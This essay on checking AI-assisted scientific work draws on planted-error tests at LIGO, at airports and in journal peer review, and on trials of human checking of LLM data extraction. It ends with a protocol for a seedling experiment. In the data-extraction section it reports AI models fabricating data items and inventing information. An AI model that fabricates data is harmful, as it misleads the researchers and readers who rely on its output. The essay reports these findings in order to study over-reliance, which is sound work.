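The gain in MASAI may not carry over to scientific work, because marks on a mammogram are unusually easy to check. The radiologist only has to look at the marked area, which is much quicker than judging a flag about a study's methods. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which the task was closer to judging methods. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a much older model than those now in use. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but Sánchez suggests they couldn't easily tell good advice from bad, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

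Radiologists also answer the same question repeatedly. Eleven of the 16 radiologists in the MASAI trial read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, so they could learn where the AI tended to go wrong. A scientist may use a checking tool on only a few papers a year, each with different methods, and the tool's developers may replace it before the scientist learns its weaknesses.

Medicine also has better records of its errors than science, which has no registry of errors in published papers. The MASAI researchers compared the radiologists' decisions with laboratory tests of tissue and a regional cancer registry.

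Radiologists soon learn whether a woman they recalled has cancer, but may wait two years to hear about a cancer they missed, if they hear about it at all. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening detected 20% more cancers than standard screening among the first 80,000 women and 29% more among all of them. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the AI and perhaps trusted it more after seeing recalled women turn out to have cancer. Radiologists would learn from that feedback when to believe the AI's marks, but would learn much less about the tumours it had left unmarked.

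## Testing the checkers with planted errors

Planted errors can quickly show radiologists and scientists what they miss, because somebody already knows where the errors are. They can also test software and people together during ordinary work. Physicists, airports and medical journals have all used them.

### A false signal in the detectors

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, that look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space-time from events such as the merger of two black holes. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly. Software searched the data for candidates, but hundreds of scientists in LIGO and its European partner, Virgo, had to decide whether they were real.

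LIGO can imitate a gravitational wave by moving a detector's mirrors. According to *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014), it did this thousands of times on a fixed schedule, partly to measure how well the search software worked. These scheduled signals couldn't test the analysts' judgement, so a few members also added signals in secret, which LIGO calls blind injections. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, these members could add none, one or several, and kept the details in an envelope until the searches were over. Allowing for none was important because analysts who knew the data contained a fake could have assumed that any convincing candidate was the fake.

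A strong signal appeared on 16 September 2010. Within a minute or so, scientists on duty recognised the rising frequency of two objects spiralling into each other. They alerted partners with telescopes, who photographed parts of the sky where the signal might have come from. One likely area was in the constellation Canis Major, so people called the event the Big Dog.

The teams then spent months trying to explain the signal away. A loud disturbance had occurred in the Louisiana detector nine seconds before the apparent merger, but according to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011), the environmental sensors had recorded nothing that could account for the signal. The analysts calculated that noise would produce such a strong coincidence only once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee reviewed the work,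 and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, LIGO's Jay Marx opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was a fake.

The exercise tested the whole route from the first alert to the finished paper. O'Shaughnessy describes it in *Big Dig* as the first realistic test of the programs that estimate a signal's properties. The programs had indicated two black holes, but the team had injected the signal of a black hole and a neutron star, and in a different part of the sky from where the programs had placed it. Within hours, the scientists traced both discrepancies to the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a wrong sign for one detector. Once they allowed for these bugs, the analysis gave the right answers.

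Because any event might be a blind injection, scientists also had a reason to doubt whichever answer they preferred. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe the choice between staying up all night for a Nobel Prize and dismissing the event to get some sleep.

All this took almost six months. A participant recalls in Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It* that the team "teetered between exhilaration and exhaustion" without knowing whether the work was a joke. *Gravitational Waves* (2012) calls the exercise extreme in time and effort. But it used only one signal, so a collaboration that missed half of all such signals would have had an even chance of passing. It also tested only whether the team would miss a signal. Testing for a false discovery would have required planting a disturbance that resembled a gravitational wave but had an ordinary cause.

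An earlier exercise came closer to testing over-reliance. During the 2005 to 2007 run, the injection team happened to add a signal while the ground near the Louisiana detector was shaking. A data-quality filter discarded that period, so the signal was missing from the main list of candidates. The analysts also planned to look through the events the filter had removed, but *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that they learned the details of the injections first. The exercise therefore did not show whether they would have recovered the signal on their own.

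### False weapons in real bags

Airports use planted errors on a much larger scale. With threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. Screeners, the officers who inspect the images, press a button when they see something suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without it. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes a message that also appears when a screener misses a projection. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

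Projection makes weapons appear more often, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect described earlier. It should also help by giving screeners feedback on their performance, which they seldom get from real bags because almost none contain a bomb.

The best recent evidence on whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The study analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who detected more of the projections were also more likely to catch the smuggled items.

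That makes projection a useful measure of skill, but it doesn't show that projection improves skill, because all the screeners worked with it. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) state that projection improves detection, but their experiment compared different kinds of projected image. Maguire and Dunn drew up an American plan to test directly whether projection improves skill. The argument from rarity and feedback is good, though the airport in the 2025 study projected weapons onto only 2.9% of bags, so screeners still rarely saw one.

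Measuring one person's skill also takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. If 2.9% of bags contain a projection, that takes about 3,400 bags. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if the score has consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.9 would take almost 400 projections, by the formula they used. A journal could never test an individual referee this thoroughly, but it could measure its referees as a group.

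### Manuscripts with planted errors

Two trials at medical journals tested reviewers with planted errors before reviewers had AI to help them. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that a journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number significantly.

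Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. They planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each of three papers. Some reviewers received training between papers, either face to face or from a self-taught package, and others received none.

| Trial | Weaknesses or major errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
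|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Training had only a small effect. A later Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

These counts may be a little low, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors, and fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, the error reviewers caught most often.

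The worked example near the start assumed that a person working alone catches 60% of errors. For methodological errors in a manuscript, 30% seems more realistic. That strengthens the case for automated checks, if they can detect such errors, because a tool has to catch fewer of them to be an improvement.

Adding reviewers helps less than one would expect from the averages. Two people who each find 29% of the errors would together find about half if their misses were independent. But biased randomisation was much easier to spot than most of the other errors, so a second reviewer will often report the same errors as the first.

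### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors also make it possible to estimate how many real ones are left. Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a manuscript, and the reviewers find 12 of them (60%) along with 9 real errors. If they also found 60% of the real errors, the manuscript had 15 real errors (9 divided by 0.6), and 6 remain.

The main assumption is that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, and the reviewers found only 45% of the real errors, there were 20 real errors and 11 remain. The estimate also assumes that the reviewers' 9 other findings are genuine errors. Chance adds further uncertainty, because finding 12 of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, which would leave between 2 and 16 real errors.

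The same reasoning applies when reviewers find no real errors. If they catch 60% of planted errors, the chance that they would miss three equally difficult real ones is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, so the manuscript probably has fewer than three. When LIGO's early searches found no gravitational waves, its scientists similarly used simulated signals to calculate how common mergers could be without LIGO detecting one.

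Two independent checks can also be used to estimate how many errors remain, without planting any. Suppose a tool finds 30 errors and a person who has not seen its report finds 20, with 12 errors on both lists. The person found 12 of the tool's 30 errors, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all errors, the total would be 50. The two lists contain 38 different errors (30 + 20 − 12), so 12 would remain unfound.

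Like the worked example near the start, this estimate assumes that the tool's misses and the person's are unrelated. Usually they are related, because some errors are easy for both to find and others are hard for both. The table shows a manuscript with 100 errors that would produce the same counts. The tool finds 90% of the easy errors and 15% of the hard ones, and the person finds 60% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones.

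| | Easy errors (20) | Hard errors (80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool finds | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Person finds | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Both find | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Neither finds | 0.8 | 61.2 | 62 |

The two lists overlap mainly because both contain the easy errors. The calculation uses this overlap to estimate the share of all errors that the person finds. That estimate is too high, so the calculation gives 12 remaining errors when there are 62, and the mistake can't be detected from the three counts.

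The estimate can also be too high. If the tool mostly finds wrong numbers and the person mostly finds design faults, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total will be much too high. False alarms on either list also raise the estimate.

Over-reliance makes the estimate too low. Suppose the person reads the tool's report first and spends the time confirming its findings, so that 18 of the 20 errors they find are also on the tool's list. The estimated total falls to 33. The person and the tool have found 32 errors between them, so almost none seem to remain, but only because the person stopped looking for new ones.

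### How planting goes wrong

Planted errors are often unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with threats projected into them. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide one. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

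Screeners can learn to look for these signs instead of for weapons, especially as some airports reward or penalise them for their scores. The effect seems to be small so far. In the 2025 experiment, 83 screeners found badly aligned weapons somewhat easier to detect. The researchers estimate that if the weapons were properly aligned, screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of projections instead of 11.7%. They recommend projecting more weapons into bags, but still projecting some into trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking closely at the trays. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied also replaced at least a tenth of its images every year. An editor who plants errors in manuscripts would need to vary them too, because reviewers would soon recognise a type of error that was used often.

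Planting errors can also damage trust. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, retells the 1998 trial as an imaginary conversation between an editor and Socrates. The editor admits that when the journal told reviewers what it had done, a few felt tricked and wrote angry letters. LIGO avoided this problem by having the analysts agree to blind injections in advance. A warning need not spoil the test. In the 1998 trial, the groups that knew they were in a study found no more of the errors than the group that did not. But the groups that knew about the study may not have known about the planted errors, so a more explicit warning could still have an effect.

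The most serious danger is that a planted error stays in the record. *GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) describes a new search of LIGO's data from 2005 to 2010 with a modern program, after the team had removed every planted signal they could find in public lists and internal records. The program found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007, eight years before the first real detection. Noise would produce a candidate this strong less than once in a billion years.

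In a plot of the data, Fong and colleagues saw no sign of the rising frequency they expected, only a burst of noise at almost exactly the moment of the merger. They thought this was too much of a coincidence and suspected that someone had injected a false signal and cut it off too early. They checked a recording of the commands sent to the coils that move the detector's mirrors and found the false signal there. Only one detector had been running that day, and the older software could not search data from a single detector, which may be why nobody had put the injection on the list.

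Fong and colleagues point out that the program correctly found a merger signal in the data, so dismissing the signal because of the odd plot would have been a mistake. But the plot also prompted them to check the recording from the coils, which is not public. Without that recording, they might have announced as a discovery a signal that LIGO had planted.

LIGO already had sensible safeguards. Its public data mark each second in which a recorded injection was active, and GWOSC's catalogue entry for the Big Dog, *blind_injection*, labels it a simulated signal. These labels depend on somebody having recorded the injection. The recording of the coils was more dependable because the equipment made it automatically. Secret injections also make cheating possible, and *Simulating high-time resolution radio-telescope observations* (2022) notes that after the first real detection, LIGO and Virgo had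 to make sure nobody had planted it maliciously. Some radio-astronomy archives store a checksum with each observation, a short code calculated from the data that no longer matches if anyone alters the data later.

Editors and laboratories can apply the same precautions to documents. They can plant errors only in a copy, keep the untouched original with its checksum, and have someone outside the test hold the list of planted errors. Before publication, a program can check the final version against the list to confirm that no planted error remains.

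### Planting errors in AI-assisted work

Most of the planted-error studies from 2026 described earlier, such as those by Litvak and Zhou, test AI reviewers, not the people who rely on them. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is closer to a blind injection because it tested people, but the participants knew they were in an experiment.

A research group could run a similar test on its everyday work. It would have to plant the errors after the automated check, or the tool would catch many of them before people saw them. The errors should also be of kinds the tool doesn't cover, such as an analysis that leaves out one clinic's patients.

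To find out whether the tool makes people check less, the group would include the tool's report with a randomly chosen part of the work and withhold it from the rest. If people catch 60% of the planted errors without the report and 40% with it, the group would need about 100 planted errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one planted error a week, that would take almost four years, so a journal or several laboratories working together would be better able to run the test.

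## Changing the order and method of human checks

A research group that can't spend four years testing itself can use the results of experiments on how other people check. Most of these experiments change either when a person sees a machine's answer or what the person has to do with it. For example, a scientist can read an AI's draft and look for mistakes, or do the work first and then compare the two versions.

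Researchers have compared several ways of arranging human checks on data extraction for systematic reviews. A systematic review combines the results of all the studies on a question, and data extraction means copying details such as sample sizes, ages and outcomes from each paper into a table. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, cites earlier studies that found error rates of 34 to 36% when one person works alone, 16 to 24% when a second person verifies the table, and 14 to 16% when two people fill in separate tables and then settle the differences.

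### Two people, separately or in turn

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, requires two people to extract outcome data independently. Someone who starts from a colleague's table may accept its mistakes, so independent work should be clearly more accurate.

*A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) found only a small difference in error rates between two people extracting data independently and one person verifying the other's table. Twenty-six pairs of people each extracted data from six papers, using three methods in turn. The error rate was 15% with independent extraction and 16% with verification. Independent extraction took roughly an hour longer per paper. An earlier report of the trial by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, put the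 times at 142 minutes for independent extraction and about 90 for verification. The 2019 paper concludes that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex items.

If one person alone would have made errors in about 35% of the items, as in the earlier studies, the verifiers must have corrected more than half of those errors, even though they could simply have approved the table.

### A machine draft, verified by a person

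In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) replaced one of the people with an AI model, Claude, which filled in the table for a person to verify. They compared this with the usual human-only process in six systematic reviews already under way, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data items. The people who judged the errors did not know which process had produced which table. Some of the figures below come from Gartlehner's slides on the same study.

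| Result | People only | AI draft, verified by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Major errors | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Missed data | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Fabricated data | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Median time per study | 125 minutes | 84 minutes |

Starting with the machine was slightly more accurate overall than using only people, and it saved 41 minutes per study. The difference in major errors could easily be due to chance. In a review of nerve blocks, however, the AI-assisted process took longer, at 85 minutes compared with 60 for the human-only process.

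Fabricated data were the exception. The AI-assisted tables still contained about 75 made-up items (0.8%), compared with about 47 in the others. Most of the 75 presumably came from the model, which would mean that the person checking the draft against the paper missed them.

The study measured only the finished tables, so it does not show how carefully people checked the drafts. The judges went back to the papers to settle discrepancies between the two tables, so they could have missed a mistake that appeared in both.

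Smaller studies had similar results. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data with 85% accuracy when they had an AI's draft and 80% when they did not, and the draft reduced the time they took by about a quarter. The two people tested in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* also did better when they corrected a draft than when they started from scratch. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, which used patients' records instead of published papers, AI-assisted review was 97% accurate and manual review was 82% accurate.

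These results depend on a good draft. In an earlier test on ten papers, Claude made six errors in 160 items, so a person who approved everything would still have had an accurate table. But *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a 2026 case study in health economics, reports an average accuracy of 73% for AI extraction. A verifier would have to correct about 60% of the errors in such a draft to match the 11% error rate of the human-only process in Gartlehner and colleagues' study. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, a review of studies published since January 2025, found that AI was comparable to people overall but that its performance varied widely between tasks.

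### The machine as a second reader

In the other order, a person extracts the data first and the machine then looks for mistakes. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) used this order to avoid automation bias. People extracted every comparison from the papers. GPT-4 checked their entries against the text but could not add any on its own, and a person settled each disagreement.

A person can also keep the two extractions entirely separate. Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, did this for a review of hospital infusion pumps. The model and the people agreed on 99 of 120 items. They agreed on every item about study design but on only 60% of those about what the studies had done and found. In 13 of the 21 disagreements, the model had misclassified information, for example by confusing an effect of the pumps' data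 connection with a general effect of introducing the pumps. In two others, it had invented information.

Independent extraction makes it easy to find the items worth rechecking, but agreement does not prove that an item is right, since a person and a model can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Resolving the disagreements also takes time. In Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the two processes disagreed on 22.8% of the items. Their error rates add up to only 20%, so some of the disagreements must have been between two acceptable answers.

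It is still unclear whether this order leaves fewer errors than verifying a draft. Sanchez-Piedra and colleagues treated the human answers as correct. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* did the same when it compared the output of two AI tools with data researchers had already extracted twice. Such studies can show how often a machine differs from people, but not how many human errors it would have corrected.

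Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which are systematic reviews done under time pressure, says that review teams should not fully automate any step and that a person must verify everything the AI produces (*Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025). The group encourages using AI as a second check where only one person is available to do the work. This is sensible because the alternative is often no second check. The verification rule also allows AI to extract data first and a person to check it afterwards, an approach currently supported by better evidence.

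### Typing the data twice

People who verify an extracted table compare it with the paper by eye. This method is surprisingly poor for copying numbers from paper forms into a computer. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to three methods of entering 30 data sheets. One group typed everything once. Another typed it once and then compared the entries with the sheets. The third typed everything twice, and the computer showed where the two versions differed.

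Students who checked the data by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed the data twice, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked. Their errors gave two-thirds of them a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items measure the same thing. A follow-up, *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011), found that visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the data.

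Typing the data a second time works better than reading it over because a computer compares the two entries, so nobody has to spot the errors. People who read down a column of mostly correct numbers have to stay alert for rare mistakes, which they do badly. This may also explain why verification worked much better in data extraction, where perhaps a third of the items were wrong and the verifier kept finding mistakes to correct.

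Double entry has its own weakness. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find them. Double entry was again the most accurate method, but it was slower. Whenever students using it left an error, they had made the two entries match each other but not the original sheet, sometimes by changing a correct number to a wrong one. This cleared the computer's warning without fixing the data, as when an author edits a p-value just to clear a Statcheck warning.

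Barchard and colleagues suggest that a different person should settle the mismatches. Some clinical researchers already work this way, and *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* includes this third person in its definition of double entry.

Correcting errors doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* examined four trials of a drug against intestinal worms. Double data entry reduced errors but had little effect on the estimated infection rates or on how the researchers classified the drug's efficacy. A group with limited time should therefore use double entry for numbers that could change the result.

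### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

If people repeat every check that a machine does, most of the time the machine saves is lost. It takes less time to have people commit to an answer on only the main questions before they see the machine's answers.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for one with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants chose their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. Two more groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and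 another had no AI.

Taken together, the three measures made people significantly less likely to follow wrong suggestions than an immediate explanation did. People still accepted some wrong suggestions where they would have chosen better alone. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a laboratory that introduces such a measure should expect its members to look for ways around it. The measures helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't.

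These participants were choosing ingredients for an online experiment, a very different task from analysing their own data, so the findings may not apply to researchers. The added time is easier to estimate. A 30-second wait before each of 960 measurements would add eight hours, but writing down the expected size of an effect takes a minute or two.

### Explanations that are quick to check

People can also check more if checking becomes easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that explanations usually fail to reduce over-reliance because they don't make checking easier. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a meal and explains its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list is as hard as estimating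 the total.

"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people followed the AI's wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. When it was hard, explanations reduced over-reliance, and they helped more if they were easy to understand. People also followed fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

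Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that making people think first reduced their reliance on correct advice as well as wrong advice in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. An explanation that people can check quickly should discourage them less from following correct advice, because it helps them tell good advice from bad.

A research tool's warning should come with whatever the user needs to judge it. An author told only that "the sample size is inconsistent" has to search the whole paper, but can check the warning in a few seconds if the two conflicting sentences are shown beside it. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, researchers who worked with an AI's draft said that the draft helped them find the right passage even when the answer needed correcting.

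Links to the source are not enough by themselves. One method in the 2019 trial used software that let people mark where in the paper each item came from. Its error rate was 17%, slightly higher than for ordinary verification, and it took 20 minutes longer, perhaps because people had to place the marks themselves. Links also help only with items that are in the table. Missed data were the most common error in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, and somebody still has to search the paper to find them.

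### Practice with failures

Trainees can learn from a machine's failures before they depend on it. In the process-control experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey described earlier, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. But the training did not clearly stop people from following a wrong diagnosis, and an experiment with 24 people could easily have missed such an effect.

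The closest test with a current AI model is the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their first solutions had performed. A laboratory could give new members a few old analyses with known faults to check. This would take an afternoon and also give them some practice working without the tool.

### Responsibility and the power to say no

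Accountability reduced errors in the flight-simulator experiment described earlier, but reminding people that they were accountable made no clear difference to how they checked an AI's choice of job candidates. The maze experiment may help explain the difference, because its participants gained something specific by being right, whereas a general reminder changes neither the effort of checking nor the reward for it.

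People also need the authority to reject the machine's answer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, notes that people may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to be right. It gives the example of the algorithm that standardised British school grades in 2020, where an external advisory group could not change how the regulator used it. A laboratory student who signs off on an analysis but can't delay the paper is in much the same position.

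### A protocol for one dataset

Suppose a laboratory tests whether a fertiliser makes seedlings taller. It grows 240 seedlings in 12 trays, treats six of the trays, and measures every seedling once a week for four weeks. It records the 960 heights by hand on 12 sheets, one per tray. An AI model transcribes the sheets and analyses the data, and a checking program then tests the result.

At the end, the treated trays have an average height of 150 mm and the untreated trays 140 mm, a real difference of 10 mm. But the person who measured tray 7, an untreated one, wrote the heights in centimetres, so the tray's average goes into the file as 14. The average for the untreated trays falls to 119 mm, and the fertiliser seems to add 31 mm. The program accepts any height from 0 to 400, so it reports no problem.

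Before running a checking program, the analyst writes down what it tests and what else could go wrong. The list should include faults in the study's design and measurements as well as in the file being checked.

**2. Entering the data a second time.** Someone types in the heights without seeing the AI's transcription, a computer compares the two versions, and another person settles the differences by checking the paper sheets. This catches misread digits but not heights written in centimetres, because both versions copy those correctly from the sheets.

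**3. The analyst looks at the data before opening any report.** They count the seedlings in each group, plot the heights by tray, and write down a rough estimate of the height difference between the groups. The plot shows that the seedlings in tray 7 are much shorter than those in the other trays. Without tray 7, the analyst would expect a difference of about 10 mm, so an AI analysis that gives 31 mm needs an explanation.

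**4. The report shows what nobody has examined.** It lists every item from step 1, including those the program can't test. Each item the program can't test needs a signature from someone who can judge it.

| Item | Program's result | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Every seedling has four heights | Passed | Analyst, for running the program on the final file |
| Means and p-values match the data | Passed | Analyst, as above |
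| Every sheet uses the same units | Not examined | Person who measured the seedlings |
| Tray labels match the treatment log | Not examined | Person who applied the fertiliser |
| The test allows for seedlings sharing a tray | Not examined | Second researcher |

The last item is easy to overlook. The laboratory treated whole trays, so it has 12 independent units rather than 240, and a test that ignores this can make a chance difference look significant. The second researcher reads the analysis before signing and can hold back the paper.

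**5. Rechecking some of the work in full.** The laboratory checks all 12 labels, which takes only a few minutes. For the rest, it combines random checks with targeted ones. For the targeted checks, a computer could pick out seedlings that seem to shrink from one week to the next. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* found 11 wrong ages among 416 questionnaires that a computer had flagged as suspicious, but only one among 800 picked at random. A similar filter for age at marriage raised many false alarms.

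Targeted checks find only the kinds of error that someone has thought of, so the analyst also picks four trays at random and recalculates their averages from the paper sheets. If a fault affects three of the 12 trays, there is a 75% chance that the analyst will pick at least one of them. Picking only two trays would reduce that chance to 45%. Even with four, the analyst would miss a fault in a single tray two times out of three, which is another reason to check every label.

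Zhang and Fu (2026), in *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, recommend a similar compromise for an AI system that drafts medical guidelines. People would check the most important results and the steps where the system is weakest, because rechecking everything would cancel the time saved. They describe their proposals as hypotheses that still need testing.

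The same caution applies to most of the seedling protocol. In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured the step on similar work, "inferred" means it helped with a different task, and "untested" means only reasoning supports it. The times are rough estimates.

| Step | Evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| List what the program covers | Untested | 10 minutes |
| Enter the data twice | Tested with people typing both versions; inferred when an AI produces one | 80 minutes |
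| Have another person settle the differences | Untested | 20 minutes |
| Count, plot and estimate first | Inferred from the experiment with meals | 25 minutes |
| Mark items as passed or not examined | Inferred from the experiment with news headlines | 10 minutes |
| Check all the labels | Untested | 10 minutes |
| Check suspicious values | Tested on questionnaires | 10 minutes |
| Recalculate four trays | Untested | 40 minutes |
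| Second researcher reads the analysis, and everyone signs | Untested; evidence on accountability is mixed | 35 minutes |

The whole protocol takes four hours. To save as much time as it takes, it has to reduce the chance of an undetected error by 10 percentage points if the error would waste 40 hours, or by one point if it would waste 400. Entering the data again takes the most time, and a laboratory whose instruments record measurements directly can skip it. A laboratory that can spare only an hour should probably list what the program covers, look at the data first, mark the unexamined items and check the labels. These steps take 55 minutes and would catch the centimetre error.

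The laboratory should also record which step found each error. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), a reporting checklist for systematic reviews that use AI, asks authors to publish the AI's errors, the disagreements, the corrections and the results of any audits. After a dozen datasets, a similar log would show which steps keep finding errors and which have found none. A step that finds nothing may be unnecessary, or the people doing it may have stopped looking. Planting a few errors would help to tell which.
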